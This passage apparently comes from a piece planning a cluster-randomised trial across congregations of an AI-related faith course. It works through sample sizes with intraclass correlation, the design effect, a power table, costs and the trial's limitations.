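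7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 170

People in one congregation resemble each other. They chose the same church, hear the same sermons and often vote the same way. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if members are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all give the same answer. With 20 people per congregation and a correlation of 0.05, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.95. Each group then needs about 332 people from 17 congregations, so the two groups need 34 congregations in total.

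The correlation of 0.05 and the size of the effect are both assumptions. The table gives the total number of congregations under other assumptions, still with 20 people in each.

| Rise in support | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 40% to 55% | 22 | 34 | 50 |
| From 40% to 50% | 46 | 76 | 112 |
| From 40% to 45% | 182 | 300 | 444 |

Each additional person surveyed in a congregation adds less information than the last. If the correlation between answers within a congregation is 0.05, 20 members provide about as much information as 10 unrelated people, and 100 members about as much as 17. The baseline survey will give a rough estimate of the real correlation, so the organization can add congregations before the coin toss if the estimate is high.

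Some congregations will withdraw and some people won't answer the second survey, so a sensible plan would be to recruit 40 congregations with 25 people in each. Paying these 1,000 people $20 for each of two surveys would cost $40,000. A pollster and someone to keep in touch with the pastors would probably cost more than that, but the total could fit within the $300,000 limit on FLI's religious grants. Finding the congregations would be harder than raising the money, since AI and Faith and IST tried out their courses with only eight local partners.

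A trial of 34 congregations could miss a small effect. The organization would need about 300 to have a good chance of detecting a rise in support from 40% to 45%. A disappointing result from 34 would show that a 15-point gain was unlikely, but the course might still have a smaller effect. The organization should decide beforehand the smallest gain that would justify ten hours of each member's time, and publish that figure with the plan.

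The congregations would also be volunteers, who are probably more curious about AI than most. And the trial would compare the whole course with waiting, so it couldn't show whether the religious language mattered. To test that, the organization could give half the congregations a version with Scripture and half a version without. But the difference in effect between two courses is likely to be smaller than between a course and nothing, so detecting it would take many more congregations. Pastors might also refuse to teach the version without Scripture.
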